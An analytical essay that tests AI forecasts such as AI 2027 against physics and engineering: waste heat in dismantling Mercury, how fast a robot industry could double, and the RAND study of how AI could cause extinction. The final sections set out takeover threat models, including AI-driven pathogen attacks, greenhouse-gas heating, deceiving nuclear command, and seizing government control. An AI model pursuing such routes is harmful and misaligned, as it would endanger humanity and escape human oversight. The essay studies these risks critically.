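If half the power becomes heat, the formula gives 53 years at 4,000 K, 168 years at 3,000 K and 850 years at 2,000 K. The time varies inversely with the fourth power of temperature, so halving the temperature makes the job take sixteen times as long. The formula also uses a constant radiating area, but Mercury's surface area would decrease as the planet shrank. Accounting for this makes complete removal take five-thirds as long, or about 90, 280 and 1,400 years.

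The result is about as sensitive to f, the fraction of power wasted, as to temperature. Armstrong and Sandberg allot only a tenth of the power to launching, so f could approach 0.9, which would make every estimated time nine times longer. If the machinery wasted only a tenth of its power, every estimate would be nine times shorter, and the 168 years would become 19. That would require equipment hot enough to glow white to mine, receive power and launch material extremely efficiently.

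thequantummilkman considered several ways round the limit and was pessimistic about most of them. Refrigerators don't help, because the hot side of a refrigerator also has to stay solid. Nor does storing the heat in the planet. At full power, Mercury would warm by more than two kelvins a second even if the heat spread evenly, and heat actually creeps through rock extremely slowly. A more promising idea is to throw material only a few hundred metres up and have a passing satellite catch it, so that much of the heat appears in the satellite instead of on the ground.

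The 31-year schedule for dismantling the whole planet therefore fails. On the paper's own energy budget, even machinery that worked at 4,000 K would need centuries. This hardly matters for the paper's original purpose, because a few centuries are negligible compared with the billions of years in which aliens could have arrived, but it matters a great deal for forecasts of what could happen by 2035.

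### A thinner swarm

The obvious reply is that a swarm doesn't need the whole planet. For a sphere of uniform density, binding energy goes as the fifth power of the radius. Removing the outermost fraction α of the mass therefore takes a fraction

1 − (1 − α)^(5/3) ≈ (5/3)α

of the total energy. Removing 1% of Mercury takes about 1.7% of the energy, and at 3,000 K that brings 168 years down to 2.8.

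One per cent of Mercury might well be enough material. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that half of the planet, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would form a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. They call this ample, and think the most likely structure is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. The film alone would weigh 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, or 0.1% of Mercury. The table gives the shortest dismantling times possible within the limits set by waste heat, assuming the radiating surface stays constant.

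| Surface temperature | Whole planet, half the power becomes heat | Whole planet, nine-tenths becomes heat | Outer 1%, half becomes heat | Outer 0.1%, half becomes heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 480 years | 11 months | 1 month |
| 3,000 K | 168 years | 1,500 years | 2.8 years | 3 months |
| 2,000 K | 850 years | 7,600 years | 14 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 K | 13,600 years | 122,000 years | 226 years | 23 years |

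These are lower limits, and the shorter ones are implausible as schedules. To clear 1% of Mercury in 2.8 years, machines would have to dig up, process and launch half a kilogram of rock every second from every square metre of the planet, at a temperature that would melt iron. At 1,000 K, which machinery might conceivably withstand, a swarm made of the thinnest film would take a couple of decades.

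The mass needed also depends on what the swarm is for. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes a swarm of space habitats with a mass of at least 10¹⁹ tons, about 3% of Mercury's mass. The swarm would generate less than 1% of the Sun's output, and its material would come from the asteroids, the Kuiper Belt and the moons of the giant planets as well as Mercury.

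AI 2027 requires far less material, only trillions of tons. One trillion tonnes is about three billionths of Mercury. Lifting that much off the planet would take 9 × 10²¹ joules, and if an equal amount of energy became heat, a surface at 1,000 K could radiate it away in 36 minutes. Waste heat is therefore no objection to the scenario as written. Whether robots could build enough mines and launchers by 2035 is more doubtful, and depends on how fast industry could grow.

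### The forum exchanges

Kokotajlo went further in the forum than AI 2027 does. He thought that with mature technology, building a swarm might take a couple of years, or less than one, depending on how fast self-reproducing machines could double. He recalled that the paper used a doubling time of five years. He suggested that a doubling time of six months might reduce the 30 years to three, and that a doubling time of one month might reduce them to about six months. As evidence that such rates were possible, he mentioned grass, which he remembered as doubling in about a month, and the comparison with car factories that also appears in AI 2027.

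But the five years in the paper is the delay between launching material and getting power from it. The doubling time is only about eight months, since power rises from about 3 × 10⁹ to about 10²⁴ watts, or 48 doublings, in 31 years. With a doubling time of five years, power would have grown only about 75-fold. Forty-eight doublings take 24 years at six months each and four years at one month each, so Kokotajlo's estimates were about eight times too short for a project that starts with one square kilometre. Starting with a thousand square kilometres would save ten doublings. He was right that the doubling time matters most early on, but waste heat sets a limit that faster doubling can't remove.

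One reader gave an 80% chance that known physics rules out machines that could multiply fast enough, and mentioned thermodynamics as a likely obstacle. Another, weverka, pointed out that mirrors cannot make a target brighter than the light source, so the most power they could focus on Mercury is the Sun's output multiplied by the square of the ratio of Mercury's radius to the Sun's. weverka took the Sun's radius to be half a million times Mercury's and concluded that the paper needed a billion times more power than physics allows. The Sun's radius is actually about 285 times Mercury's, which puts the limit at 4.7 × 10²¹ watts, still about 200 times less than the paper needed.

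But the limit doesn't apply to this plan. In the paper, mirrors focus light onto heat engines or solar cells, which turn it into useful work that the collectors can beam elsewhere. Electricity can make a small object hotter than the Sun, as laboratories have shown, provided enough of the original energy escapes as waste heat. One of the paper's two authors joined the discussion and confirmed that they had not assumed mirrors shining on Mercury.

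weverka then pointed out that equipment on the surface would melt, and this objection held up. It too came with an exaggerated number. A radiator at a few thousand kelvins would supposedly have to be over a billion times the area of Mercury, but getting rid of 10²⁴ watts at 3,000 K takes about 3,000 times its area.

The paper's author conceded that waste heat was "by no means trivial" and might slow down concentrated mining. He now preferred foil collectors so light that the biggest asteroids would supply enough material, with no need to mine Mercury. The asteroid belt does have enough mass, at about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, or seven times that of the thousandth-of-a-millimetre film, and mining at many scattered sites spreads out the heat. His main worry was scheduling how many of each type of machine to build at each moment.

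### The critics' credentials

In a separate discussion, Rick Korzekwa also raised the heat problem. According to *Rick Korzekwa*, his staff profile at the research organisation FAR.AI, he has a PhD from the University of Texas at Austin, where he specialised in experimental plasma physics and nonlinear optics. He calculated that 10²⁴ watts would heat Mercury to about 7,000 K even if the process were 90% efficient. The correct figure is about 12,400 K, so the problem is worse than he calculated. He thought the overall picture would still hold but the job would take a few orders of magnitude longer. That estimate is about right for the whole planet.

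thequantummilkman, whose analysis is the most complete, gives no credentials. The blogger also made a slip, putting the sunlight that falls on Mercury at 6.5 × 10¹⁵ watts when it is 1.7 × 10¹⁷, though the heat calculation doesn't use that number. weverka mentions correcting optical scientists at conferences but claims no formal qualification. On the other side, someone defending the paper appealed to Sandberg's authority as a physicist, when his doctorate is in computational neuroscience.

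A trained physicist and an anonymous blogger both found the problem, and each got a number wrong. Readers could identify the errors because both critics had shown their working. Repeating a calculation like this one is a better check than relying on a critic's credentials. Specialist knowledge is more useful for deciding what to calculate, and here the critics chose only a few calculations.

### What a planetary scientist would ask

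A planetary scientist would check Mercury's composition early. The planet is about 70% metal, but Armstrong and Sandberg note that the core is richer in iron than the surface, and that the first collectors might have to contain less iron. This is a bigger problem for a thin swarm than for the original plan, because a project that used only the outer 1% of Mercury would remove a layer of silicate rock about 15 kilometres deep and never reach the core. Sandberg told MIRI that he and Armstrong had considered a "steampunk" fallback, in which iron mirrors heat boilers, in case Mercury lacked the elements for solar cells. That design would need iron, which is the hardest metal to reach.

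Rock also varies from place to place. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*, a forum essay whose author disclaims expertise in nanotechnology, argues that a self-copying machine needs particular elements in fairly fixed proportions. A machine designed for a planet's average composition may end up on a plain of almost pure silicate. It will then need roads, trucks and central factories, which take time to build. The essay also estimates that breaking rock into its elements takes about 10 megajoules per kilogram. Even with the Sun permanently overhead and no losses, the sunlight reaching Mercury could process only about 9.5 metres' depth of rock a year, so the project depends on power from orbit almost from the start.

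Joints and bearings would also have to survive surface temperatures that swing between roughly 700 K at noon and 100 K before dawn. A day on Mercury lasts 176 Earth days, so a single solar array near the equator would spend about 88 Earth days at a time in the dark. Armstrong and Sandberg do not mention night in their account of the plan.

Planetary scientists' most relevant published work is on ore processing. Philip Metzger, a planetary physicist at the University of Central Florida, has studied how to start an industry on the Moon. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, estimate that starting one would take as little as 12 tonnes of equipment landed over about 20 years. People on Earth would operate the machines remotely at first, and the machines would become fully autonomous later. By the end, the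 industry would have a mass of between 156 and 40,000 tonnes.

The lunar plan differs from the Mercury plan mainly in its staged start, since the Mercury plan assumes complete automation on the first day. According to Fortune's *Yes We Can Build Industry in Space and We Should Start Now* (2016), the lunar industry would begin with simple tasks, building structures from mined metal and making propellant from water, and would manufacture equipment later. Engineers say a factory has materials closure if it can make all its own parts from local material. This is much harder to achieve for electronics than for girders. NASA studied a 100-ton self-reproducing lunar factory in 1980, as Metzger recalls in *Economic Pathways to Space Mining* (2017). Sandberg told MIRI that this study was "ancient by now" and that better designs would help establish how large a seed factory has to be and how fast it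 can copy itself.

In the lunar estimates, growth from 12 tonnes to 156 in 20 years means doubling every 5.4 years, and growth from 12 to 40,000 in the same period means doubling every 1.7 years. These figures somewhat understate the speed, because the 12 tonnes would not all arrive at the start. At those rates, the 48 doublings in the Mercury plan would take roughly 80 to 260 years. Metzger and colleagues were not modelling superintelligent engineers, so their figures don't refute a faster forecast, but they do indicate how much of its speed has to come from the AI.

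The remaining worry is debris from collisions and stray material. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that collectors would need careful coordination to avoid collisions, and refer to published orbit designs. A specialist in orbital dynamics would also want to know what happens to the fragments if collectors do collide, and to launched material that misses its target. Clearing 1% of Mercury in 2.8 years means launching about 37 billion tonnes a second. If one part in a million missed, 37,000 tonnes of debris a second would enter orbits close to collector film a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

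### Epoch AI's proposal

People checked the Mercury claim piecemeal, in blog posts and comment threads, because it was nobody's job. Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that it should be somebody's, since people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Whether that is plausible depends on how hard the spacecraft are to develop as well as on how capable the AIs are. Even AI 2040's supplement on space is mainly about who would own the resources.

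Under the proposal, a researcher chooses one technology, defines it concretely, and states assumptions about the AI, such as the number of AI workers, how fast they think and what machinery they control. The researcher then estimates how long those workers would need, or what resources they would use, and varies the assumptions to see which ones affect the estimate.

Epoch AI anticipates the objection that people have done this already. Economists have modelled how AI would affect growth, but a GDP figure doesn't show when anyone could build a particular machine. Others have pointed to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. Their growth proves that physical things can multiply quickly but is weak evidence about factories. Exploratory engineering comes closest, though it usually lacks any explicit assumption about the AI doing the work. The essay calls Armstrong and Sandberg's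 work a striking example of exploratory engineering, but doesn't mention waste heat.

Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky and Clarke against the objection that the future is too uncertain for such estimates to be worth anything, and adds that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than predicting its date. This is a reasonable defence of exploratory engineering, but it gives less support to the proposal itself, which concerns how long development would take, because nobody could have worked out from Tsiolkovsky's equation that development would take 41 years.

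The hardest objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Forecasters can instead model something weaker, such as a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the best human experts. If these AIs could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, forecasters would at least learn which further abilities the forecast relies on. Unless it follows from physical law, a negative result is weaker than a positive one, because a smarter AI might find a design that nobody had considered. For example, no AI could make a surface at 3,000 K radiate more than the Stefan-Boltzmann law allows, although an intelligent one would waste less power, launch less mass or mine asteroids instead.

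Under the proposal, a researcher studying a Mercury swarm would specify the film, the number of AI engineers and the robots they start with. The researcher would then estimate how long it would take to design a factory that can copy itself from Mercury's surface rock, and how quickly the number of factories could double. Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of this type, Damon Binder's estimate that a minimal solar power system built by abundant robot labour could double in weeks.

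## Engineering checks on robots, factories and energy

Robots could build the mines and launchers for AI 2027's satellites by 2035 only if industry grew very fast. That claim and the similar one in AI 2040 are easiest to check as doubling times. If output grows by a factor F over a period t, it doubles every

T = t × ln 2 / ln F

In a footnote, AI 2040 forecasts that average wealth would rise about 200-fold in the 2030s if the deal recommended by the AI Futures Project were adopted. The footnote's figure for the world economy is garbled, but if it is also meant to be 200-fold, world output would double 7.6 times in ten years, or about once every 16 months.

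In AI 2027, the robot economy makes a million robots a month by the end of 2028 and doubles in about a year or somewhat less. Kokotajlo and colleagues also describe economic growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32, over a few years. That would shorten today's doubling time of twenty years to about 7.6 months. Countries that developed especially fast, such as China, have sometimes doubled their economies in less than a decade.

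The build-up starts with a conversion like that of the Second World War, when governments switched car plants to making aircraft and tanks, redirected raw materials and rerouted transport. The robot economy doesn't need its own mines and power stations until it is about as large as the human one. Going from, say, 10,000 robots a month to a million within a year takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 55 days. Converting car plants might achieve that, but only once, because it relies on plants that already exist. After that, growth depends on how fast the robots can build new plants.

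### Forethought's industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the most general case for rapid industrial growth. It describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally very small machines build things to order near the limits of physics. In the last stage, the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

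Forethought expects the human stage to raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. It assumes that expert guidance makes workers twice as productive, that better-run organisations triple output, and that twice as many people do manual work, presumably because AI has taken their office jobs. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which Forethought rounds down. The factors may overlap, since workers are more productive partly because their organisation is well run. In the robot stage, factories using present physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, so even this would be six times as fast.

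Forethought expects industry to grow more slowly than AI ability. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but Forethought thinks it will take years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even after someone perfects the design. This is somewhat at odds with AI 2027, in which factories reach a rate of 12 million robots a year twelve months after superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues nonetheless say they basically agree with Forethought on the subject.

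### Growth with present machinery

Damon Binder has tested the yearly doubling time against government statistics. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he has a doctorate in physics from Princeton and works on biosecurity at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he assumes that AI and robots replace every worker while factories keep today's techniques. The limit on growth is then how fast existing equipment can produce more of itself.

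He calculates this from American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. If every industry grows at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists each industry's output, A is the materials and services it uses up, D is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K is the equipment it needs. Everything left over goes into new equipment. With only one industry, g would be the yearly surplus divided by the value of the equipment. Machinery worth $100 that yielded a surplus of $60 a year would grow at a rate of 0.6 a year and double in ln 2 / 0.6 years, or 14 months.

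The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row adds a cost to the row above.

| Assumption | Today's operating hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy need twice the equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment takes a month to arrive and buildings six months | 18 | 14 | 9 |
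| People consume part of the growth | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The price of robots makes little difference to the doubling time. A humanoid that costs $30,000 and does work worth $260,000 a year pays for itself in six weeks. Making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time at wartime hours from 11 months to 18. Poorer ores don't matter much either, but oil does, because building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil.

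The 16 months implied by AI 2040 is well within the table's range. However, these rates belong to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today and would make up 17% at maximum growth. Binder shows how the changeover works with a simple model, in which investors put a share s of GDP into a robot sector that reinvests everything it makes. If k is the value of equipment needed per dollar of yearly output, the economy takes

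T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

to double. Because s is inside a logarithm, a much smaller investment causes only a moderate delay. Binder gets about five years if investors commit 13% of GDP and about twelve years if they commit 0.1%.

His detailed model keeps living standards constant and tracks energy output, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size. With factories running day and night, energy output doubles in 2.4 years, or about four years once he allows for construction. With plausible saving rates, doubling takes four to five years. In one typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

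To test the comparison with wartime conversion, Binder also lets the model's planner scrap or repurpose existing buildings and machines, but this saves a few months at most. Most of the surplus is in housing, offices, shops and hospitals, which are of little use for making steel.

Both scenarios grow faster than Binder's model allows. In AI 2027, robots fill parts of the ocean about two years after superintelligence, but energy output in the model has not doubled by then. If full automation arrived on the first day of 2030 and every doubling after the second took 14 months, the decade would contain 4.9 doublings, or about 30-fold growth, compared with 200-fold in AI 2040. Both forecasts therefore need AI to improve the machinery as well as run it, which both assume. One easy improvement is to leave out everything in a factory that exists only for human workers. The model's economy then doubles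 in 7 months on fossil fuels, roughly what AI 2027 requires, but in 17 months on today's solar power.

### A solar power system built for speed

Energy is the slowest part of Binder's economy to expand, and it is also a part where physics sets fairly clear limits. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself until it has collected the energy needed to make another set of panels. The time this takes is the energy payback time. If it is P, then even with everything else free,

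doubling time ≥ P × ln 2

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designed a system that lasts one year. Its panels are plastic film weighing 100 grams per square metre, much like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. The light-absorbing layers are half a micrometre thick. Robots unroll the film and staple it to the ground.

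The first step is easy to check. Making a square metre of film takes 4.1 megajoules. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night, of which the film delivers about 40, so it repays its energy in

4.1 × 10⁶ J / 40 W ≈ 102,000 s

or 28 hours. Cables, converters, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line raise this to 10.4 days.

The factories that make these things also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they are always nearly new, so they have had little time to repay it. Binder adds a term that rises with the growth rate:

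g = 1 / (10.4 + 154g)

with g measured per day. The solution is 0.054, which means doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to process materials and build factories makes it 16. Across four designs, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if every link in the supply chain adds twelve days of transport.

This is the kind of technology-by-technology estimate that Epoch AI has called for, and because Binder publishes his parts list, others can criticise it item by item. The absorbers are perovskites, which manufacturers do not yet use at this scale. At 100 terawatts, a bit over five times humanity's present power use, the system would need more caesium and iodine than all known reserves contain, though seawater holds plenty of iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. A catalyst in the batteries has to last a year (8,760 hours), but laboratories have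 run it for only hundreds of hours. Binder developed the design and sized the factories with help from the AI model Claude. A solar engineer might first check something simpler, such as whether 11 grams of steel staples per square metre would hold plastic film down in a storm.

Even if every part of the calculation worked, it would give a limit for energy alone. In the version of Binder's model with a 7-month doubling time, making energy free shortens that time only to about 5.5 months, because machine tools and steel then become the limit. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips may be tighter limits than energy, but finds them harder to analyse from first principles because their supply chains are long.

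### The comparison with living things

Kokotajlo and colleagues also point to plants and insects that double in weeks, and they imagine an engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Their arithmetic is sound, since a single cell a thousandth of a millimetre across would need about 88 doublings, or 44 days, to cover the ocean surface. By the same arithmetic, natural algae could also cover the oceans, but they run out of nutrients or other organisms eat them.

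An alga finds its ingredients dissolved in the water around it, whereas a factory's copper and iron may come from different continents. Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but cannot generate electricity, move energy over long distances or hold a stable large structure. He cannot rule out doubling times of several days for nanotechnology, if tiny machines could do all their work locally and avoid transmission.

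| Estimate | Doubling time | Materials | Tools | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, robot economy of 2028 | About a year, less with trade | From human suppliers at first, later from its own mines | Converted factories, with robots that superintelligences design | Robots, plus displaced workers who follow AI instructions |
| Forethought, robot factories | About a year at first | As in present industry | Present physical technology | Robots under AI direction |
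| Binder, present machinery | 9 to 18 months before extra consumption | Poorer ores and costlier energy | Existing types of machine | Robots at $30,000 each, plus computing |
| Binder, minimal solar system | 10 days to a month, for energy only | Plastic, aluminium, copper, steel and iron ore, with scarce caesium and iodine | Perovskite cells and iron-air batteries at a scale nobody has reached | Unlimited robots |
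| Algae and insects | Hours to weeks | Already in the surrounding water or food | The organism itself | None |

### Parts, freight and chips

George Hotz, whose company comma makes a device about as complicated as a mobile phone, thinks forecasters underestimate physical work. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he describes suppliers who send the wrong part, components that miss their specification or fail after 20 minutes, and chips that warp in the oven. Sea freight from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make, with humans "barely in the loop". He says these problems are manageable, but that human speed is generally not the limit, so faster thinking wouldn't help much. He also asks whether anyone considered barnacles on the ocean data centre that AI 2040 depicts.

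How much a delay matters depends on how fast everything else is growing. Three months to make a chip doesn't stop a manufacturer from making twice as many next year, but someone has to commit the materials three months early, while the economy is still smaller. The delay makes an input more expensive by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time)

The table applies this to Hotz's delays and to factory construction, assuming that builders must commit all the resources on the first day. Builders actually commit them gradually, so Binder halves the construction delay.

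| Delay | Doubling every 16 months (AI 2040) | Doubling every 7.6 months (AI 2027) | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea freight, 3 weeks | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.6 |
| Chip fabrication, 3 months | 1.14 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Tesla's Shanghai factory, 168 days | 1.3 | 1.7 | 46 |
| A slow factory, 2 years | 2.8 | 9 | 17 million |

Hotz was criticising AI 2040, but at that scenario's growth rate the chip delay he describes adds only 14% to the cost of a chip. His examples are a much stronger objection to forecasts of doubling in weeks. In Binder's solar energy system, no process takes longer than about a week, but the converters contain silicon switches made in a chip factory. If the switches took three months to make, the doubling time would rise from 16 days to around three weeks, by a rough recalculation. The effect is modest because the system needs little silicon. Robots and computers need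 much more, so a three-month wait would seriously hinder monthly doubling for them.

Better planning could remove some of these delays. Wrong parts and missed specifications are largely information problems, and an AI that could check every drawing and order would presumably catch many of them. A chip spends part of its three months in production waiting for busy machines, and spare machines would shorten the wait. Builders could avoid most freight by putting factories next to each other. They could also fly in light parts such as chips, but flying heavy ones such as girders would almost never make sense. By the figures Binder uses, flying a kilogram 10,000 kilometres takes 65 megajoules, compared with 0.4 on the largest container ships and 13 to make a kilogram of steel.

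Other delays come from chemistry and physics. Refining copper with electricity takes about a week, and a stronger current would make the metal grow in spikes. Kilns and cast steel have to cool, and a solar farm finished at sunset produces no power until morning. AI might find a different process, but better scheduling won't speed up the existing one. Construction can be sped up, but only to a point. Most large factories take one to two years to build, Tesla's took under six months, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could build one in three to six months.

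Testing is the delay that best supports Hotz's argument. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat and vibration, but they often learn how a product fails by waiting for it to fail. If a solar energy system doubled every 16 days and a fault appeared after six months, the system would by then be about 2,700 times larger, and nearly all of it would be too new to have shown the fault. A cautious builder would pause to test each design, which would lengthen the doubling time.

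### Iron and copper by 2030

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh disputes the date of AI 2027's ending. He accepts that superintelligence is possible, but objects that forecasters treat the physical world like a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always wins. He argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. On the separate question of how AI might cause extinction, he thinks a coordinated attack on humanity would be impossible to prepare in secret.

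Based on Binder's parts list, supplying humanity's present 18 terawatts with his minimal system would take about 500 million tonnes of iron and 16 million tonnes of copper. Mines now produce roughly 1.6 billion tonnes of iron and 23 million tonnes of copper a year, so they would take about four months to produce the iron and eight months to produce the copper. Hauling that much would not rule out a 2030 date.

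In AI 2027, the robot economy fills large parts of the ocean by early 2030, then covers prairies and icecaps. Solar panels over a sixth of the world's land would yield about 1,000 terawatts. Building them would take as much iron as is now mined in 17 years and as much copper as is mined in 38. Growing from 18 to 1,000 terawatts takes 5.8 doublings. If each took 7.6 months, there would be time for fewer than two between the end of 2028 and early 2030. Unless the robots left most of their territory without power, their doubling time would have to fall below three months during 2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues think such speeds may eventually be possible, but the roughly yearly doubling they give for 2028 is too slow to produce the world they describe in 2030.

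Kaveh's argument about the prairies is therefore well supported. It is weaker evidence about the date of extinction, because the AI controls governments and armies before it builds there and could attack without covering the Earth in factories.

### When a tenth of the inputs grows slowly

Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expect advanced chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chip-making equipment is only a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that building more of it early can make up for long lead times. He also said that he had not investigated in detail and that one of his larger sectors might contain a hidden bottleneck. Another reader suggested that older types of chip would be much easier to scale up than the most advanced ones.

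An input can be a small part of the cost and still set the pace. Suppose a robot factory is meant to double the stock of robots every three months, and nine-tenths of its inputs can keep up. The remaining tenth, perhaps precision bearings, comes from a supply chain that doubles once a year. Each robot needs its bearings, the suppliers have no spare capacity at the start, and robots never wear out. Robot production can then only double each year, and after t years the stock has grown by a factor of

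1 + 4(2ᵗ − 1)

| Years | Planned growth of the stock | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| 2 | 256-fold | 13-fold |
| 3 | 4,096-fold | 29-fold |

The stock soon settles into doubling once a year, whatever the size of the slow share. The result would be the same if bearings were a hundredth of the inputs.

Spare capacity postpones the problem. If robot makers used only 1% of the world's bearings at first and could outbid every other buyer, they could keep to the plan for about 2.2 years, by which time the stock of robots would have grown more than 400-fold. This is the best argument for a fast start like the one in AI 2027, because an economy that begins small can draw on a large one. The argument holds only if no essential part is already in short supply.

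Engineers could also redesign the robots, but to stay on schedule they would have to cut the number of bearings in each robot eightfold every year. Speeding up the suppliers is the more lasting remedy, but how well it works depends on why they are slow. Robots and investors can help if the suppliers lack workers or money, but extra robots won't help much if the suppliers depend on a process that takes a fixed time or on machines that only one company knows how to build. Someone who works in the bearing industry would know which of these is the problem, while a table of 398 industries averages out such details.

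### What robots can do now

Carmakers including Mercedes-Benz have tried out humanoid robots in their factories. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, large language models can now operate robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and hobbyists have connected them to homemade robots. The essay argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because those jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and physical prediction.

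Even if that is right about control, manufacturers still have to make the robot bodies cheaply. Binder estimates that a humanoid now costs in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because manufacturers make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering. He adds that current humanoids may lack dexterity and intelligence. At $200,000, a robot that did the work he assumes would take about nine months to pay for itself, instead of six weeks.

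None of this is much evidence about whether industry can expand itself. A humanoid in a car plant does one job among many, the plant depends on thousands of suppliers, and the robot isn't making robots. Binder cites a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that factories might make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, with mature types of robot doubling every 10 to 16 months. The AI 2027 scenario reaches 12 million a year by the end of 2028. More direct evidence would be the share of a robot's parts that other robots make without human help, the hours of human work each robot still requires, and the time a robot crew takes to open a second factory.

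## Specialist checks on how AI could cause extinction

In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases, so that ending depends on biology as well as industry. The closest thing to an outside check on that attack is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND. It came out in May 2025, a month after AI 2027, but is not a review of it.

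### RAND's three routes

Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a physical scientist (Vermeer himself), an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

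They examined three routes: nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. A convincing scenario for any of these would have disproved the hypothesis, but it would have remained unproven even if they found none.

The team's firmest finding is about nuclear weapons. An AI might cause their use if a government put it in the chain of command, if it deceived the people in that chain, or if it seized control of the weapons systems. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads. If an AI launched them all, the explosions would miss many people, the fallout couldn't cover all usable farmland, and the fires would send less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

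The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave so few, an attacker could miss only about one person in a million. The team thought engineered pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, so the main obstacle is reaching everyone. Communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and if one person in a thousand stayed out of reach, about eight million would survive however deadly the disease was. The AI would also have to keep running after the people who maintain power stations and data centres had died. The team could not decide whether extinction by this route is a likely risk. "We cannot rule out the possibility," they write, in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could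 wipe out humanity* (2025).

The climate route came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave nowhere habitable. Vermeer and his colleagues called this a true extinction threat, though they found it unclear what AI would contribute. The difficulty would be making and storing all that gas without inspectors noticing.

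The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to cause and would not happen by accident, but that it isn't absurd to think AI could do it. They also acknowledged that an attacker might combine methods, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The danger from all three routes together is therefore greater than the separate verdicts suggest. Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution, but recommends smaller nuclear arsenals, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more AI safety research.

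### An AI already in control

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025), which campaigns on extinction risk, objected that the team should have started with how an AI could take control, rather than how it could kill everyone. It argued that people who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone, and instead show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. Its example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of the Netherlands, a country of nine million. An AI could also win people over with propaganda or pay them. Once in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan", without needing a single weapon capable of killing everyone.

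The Rotterdam example understates how much force a takeover needs, because the bombing came on the fifth day of a ground invasion. But the general point is right, and it affects each of the obstacles RAND identified. An AI that ran the governments would not have to hide a chemical industry from inspectors, and it could search for isolated communities indefinitely.

One reader replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction, so the Observatory was judging the study by a different standard. The reader added that a critic should begin by naming a technique RAND had missed. The Observatory answered that historical genocides show how easily rulers can destroy populations they already control, even with simple technology.

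The two sides are estimating different parts of one sum. If C means that AI gains lasting control and E means extinction,

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C)

RAND's evidence is mostly about an attack on a world that humans still run. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 20% chance of gaining control and that extinction follows half the time if it does. If it doesn't, suppose the chance that an attack causes extinction is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over 10%, and nearly all of it comes from cases where AI gains control. Showing that an attack without control could not cause extinction would lower the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

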